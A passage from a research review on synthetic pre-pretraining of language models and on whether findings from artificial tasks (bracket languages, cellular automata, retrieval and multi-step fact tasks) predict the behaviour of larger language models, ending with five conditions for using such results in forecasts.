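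Their controls rule out some simple explanations. Training first on random strings gave worse results than skipping the extra phase, so the benefit didn't come from just any warm-up. Strings that imitated the bracket language's short-range statistics but didn't follow its rule helped less than real bracket strings. The researchers also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on text, the model did better with only these heads than with a random half, so it was apparently still using them.

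In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models on cellular automata with 12 by 12 grids before training them on text. Each sequence used a new small neural network with random weights to update the cells, so the model had to infer the rule from context. After 164 million automaton tokens, models with up to 3 billion parameters learned text up to 1.6 times as fast and reached a perplexity about 4 to 6 percent lower in most tests. Resetting the attention weights before the text phase hurt more than resetting any other part. Attention heads that match repeated tokens, as induction heads do, were 22 times as common after the automaton phase as in untrained models. The effect on reasoning was smaller, with the share of GSM8K problems solved within 32 attempts rising from 36.6 to 37.9 percent.

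These gains may depend on details of the training setup. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of Lee's experiments and got a 5.4 percent improvement in perplexity. They then reduced the initial token vectors to a fiftieth of their original scale. This improved the ordinary model by 9.0 percent, and the advantage of the automaton phase disappeared.

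In further experiments with 336-million-parameter models, adding a phase of training on artificial data helped when the models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not when they trained on 1 billion. At equal total compute, the added phase never led to a lower loss than training on text alone, even when that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. The models also started to lose their skill on the artificial data as soon as text training began.

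Stern and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons with natural text as the first phase restarted the learning rate schedule and reset the optimizer between phases. In Stern and colleagues' own experiments, doing this made the text control worse. It could have contributed to Lee's surprising result that 164 million automaton tokens were a better start than 1.6 billion tokens of text.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* reports more favorable results. It tested k-Shuffle Dyck on models with 500 million to 3 billion parameters and four mixtures of training text, and found a gain of at least 0.6 points on a set of ten benchmarks in 9 of 12 cases. In a longer run, a 3-billion-parameter model with this pre-pretraining scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens of text, while one without it scored 62.0 after 84 billion. A smaller gain remained at 7 billion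 parameters. The two studies may not conflict, since Stern's main measure was loss and this paper reports benchmark scores. This paper used only one initialization scheme, however, so it can't rule out the effect Stern found.

It is also unclear which artificial tasks help. The same study found no consistent gain in grammar, but in all 12 cases models became better at repeating a list from earlier in the text. It concludes that a useful task must require retrieving something from a specific earlier position. Copying seems to require this kind of retrieval, but when Hu and colleagues had tried a language that consists of a string followed by an exact copy of it, models became worse at predicting text.

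Another task, Set, requires the model to remove duplicates from a list. Training on it lowered benchmark scores by 7.2 points on average at 3 billion parameters, although in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) it had helped GPT-2-small models with both text and code. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) repeated the bracket experiments in several languages and found consistent gains only in some setups, including most of those with its smallest English models.

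Baherwani and colleagues tested on a small scale whether artificial data can make an ability emerge earlier. They trained 160-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens of text, with and without an initial phase of training on bracket or automaton data. In-context repetition tended to emerge earlier with either kind of artificial data, even counting the extra tokens. The ability to continue a numbered list showed no consistent change in timing. These results are at most suggestive, because the test used only four seeds and the random variation in timing was large.

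A reliable benefit from pre-pretraining would show that some of the weights learned from an artificial task are useful for language, but it would leave the forecasting question open. A forecaster needs the measurements to carry over too, such as how much a plateau lengthens when the context doubles. Heads learned on the artificial task can be reusable for language even if the two kinds of data take different amounts of time to learn.

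### Synthetic predictions tested in larger models

Gopalani and Hu checked whether the symptoms of a plateau in their small models also occur in language models. During the plateau, the small models tended to repeat one token, and their internal vectors at different positions became nearly parallel. Both symptoms also appeared very early in the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, the average similarity between vectors was about 0.93 at step 150 and 0.43 at step 600. The symptoms therefore carry over, but they can't be used to tell when most abilities will appear, because they fade early in training, and some Pythia models learned to copy the number string tens of thousands of steps later.

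Allen-Zhu ran the most extensive test of whether synthetic results carry over to language models. He used synthetic tasks to compare network designs with fewer than 100 million parameters, then trained 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. One prediction was that transformers would improve with Canon layers, which give each token direct access to the three tokens before it, and they did in every matched comparison. At 8 billion parameters, a model with Canon layers needed about 30 percent fewer tokens to match the ordinary model's final MMLU score.

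The synthetic tasks had also predicted that linear models, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory, would be worse than transformers at retrieving information. Allen-Zhu gave the language models five people's birth years, mixed with unrelated text, and asked for one person's. With about 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, the best linear model with 8 billion parameters was right 68 percent of the time, while both transformers of that size were right more than 97 percent.

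On a standard set of 13 benchmarks, though, the best linear models scored slightly higher than the transformers. Two of the same kinds of linear model, Mamba and Gated DeltaNet, had ranked below the transformer on Baherwani's tasks. That ranking matches the retrieval test but would have been a poor predictor of the benchmark average.

One prediction remains untested because the language models never acquired the ability to combine two facts without writing out any reasoning. For example, a model reads that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, along with similar facts about two other pairs, and must give Bob's birth year. Transformers with fewer than 100 million parameters learned synthetic tasks with several such steps. Among the models trained on web text, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did clearly better than the 33 percent expected from guessing,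 and they reached about 50 percent.

Much smaller networks could learn this kind of skill from data that gave them constant practice, which ordinary text does not, so small size was evidently not the obstacle. A forecaster who took the required size from the synthetic task would have been wrong by a factor of more than 80. Synthetic tasks are therefore more reliable for comparing two designs than for predicting the scale at which an ability appears.

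Allen-Zhu's results also show that a test can miss a real gain. In earlier models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, most of the predicted gains were too small to distinguish from the differences between seeds. They became measurable with at least ten times as much training text, which was also of better quality.

### Conditions for using a synthetic result in a forecast

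A result from an artificial task would be a sounder basis for a forecast about language models if it met five conditions:

1. It holds on tasks with different structures, including at least one where the right tokens depend on content.
2. It survives reasonable changes to the initialization, the optimizer and the architecture. Initialization was enough to remove Lee's gain, and Zucchet's exponents changed with the other two.
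3. Each setting has enough seeds to estimate a success rate, since runs can split into successes and failures as they did on addition, and the runs last long enough to tell late learning from none.
4. Researchers can measure the quantities that determine difficulty in real text, including how often the text gives practice in the skill.
5. Someone records the prediction before testing it, and the test uses language models large enough to show the ability.

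None of Baherwani's synthetic findings meets all five. The number of attention heads is a good candidate for a proper test, because adding heads of a reasonable size helped on both tasks. A prediction that more heads will also help language models could easily fail, since Zucchet found that doubling the number of heads slightly lengthened the plateau on a task where models had to recognize the relevant token by its content. Researchers could train language models of equal width with different numbers of heads and predict which will learn in-context repetition first. Even small Pythia models acquire that ability early, so the runs could be short and ten seeds per design would be feasible.
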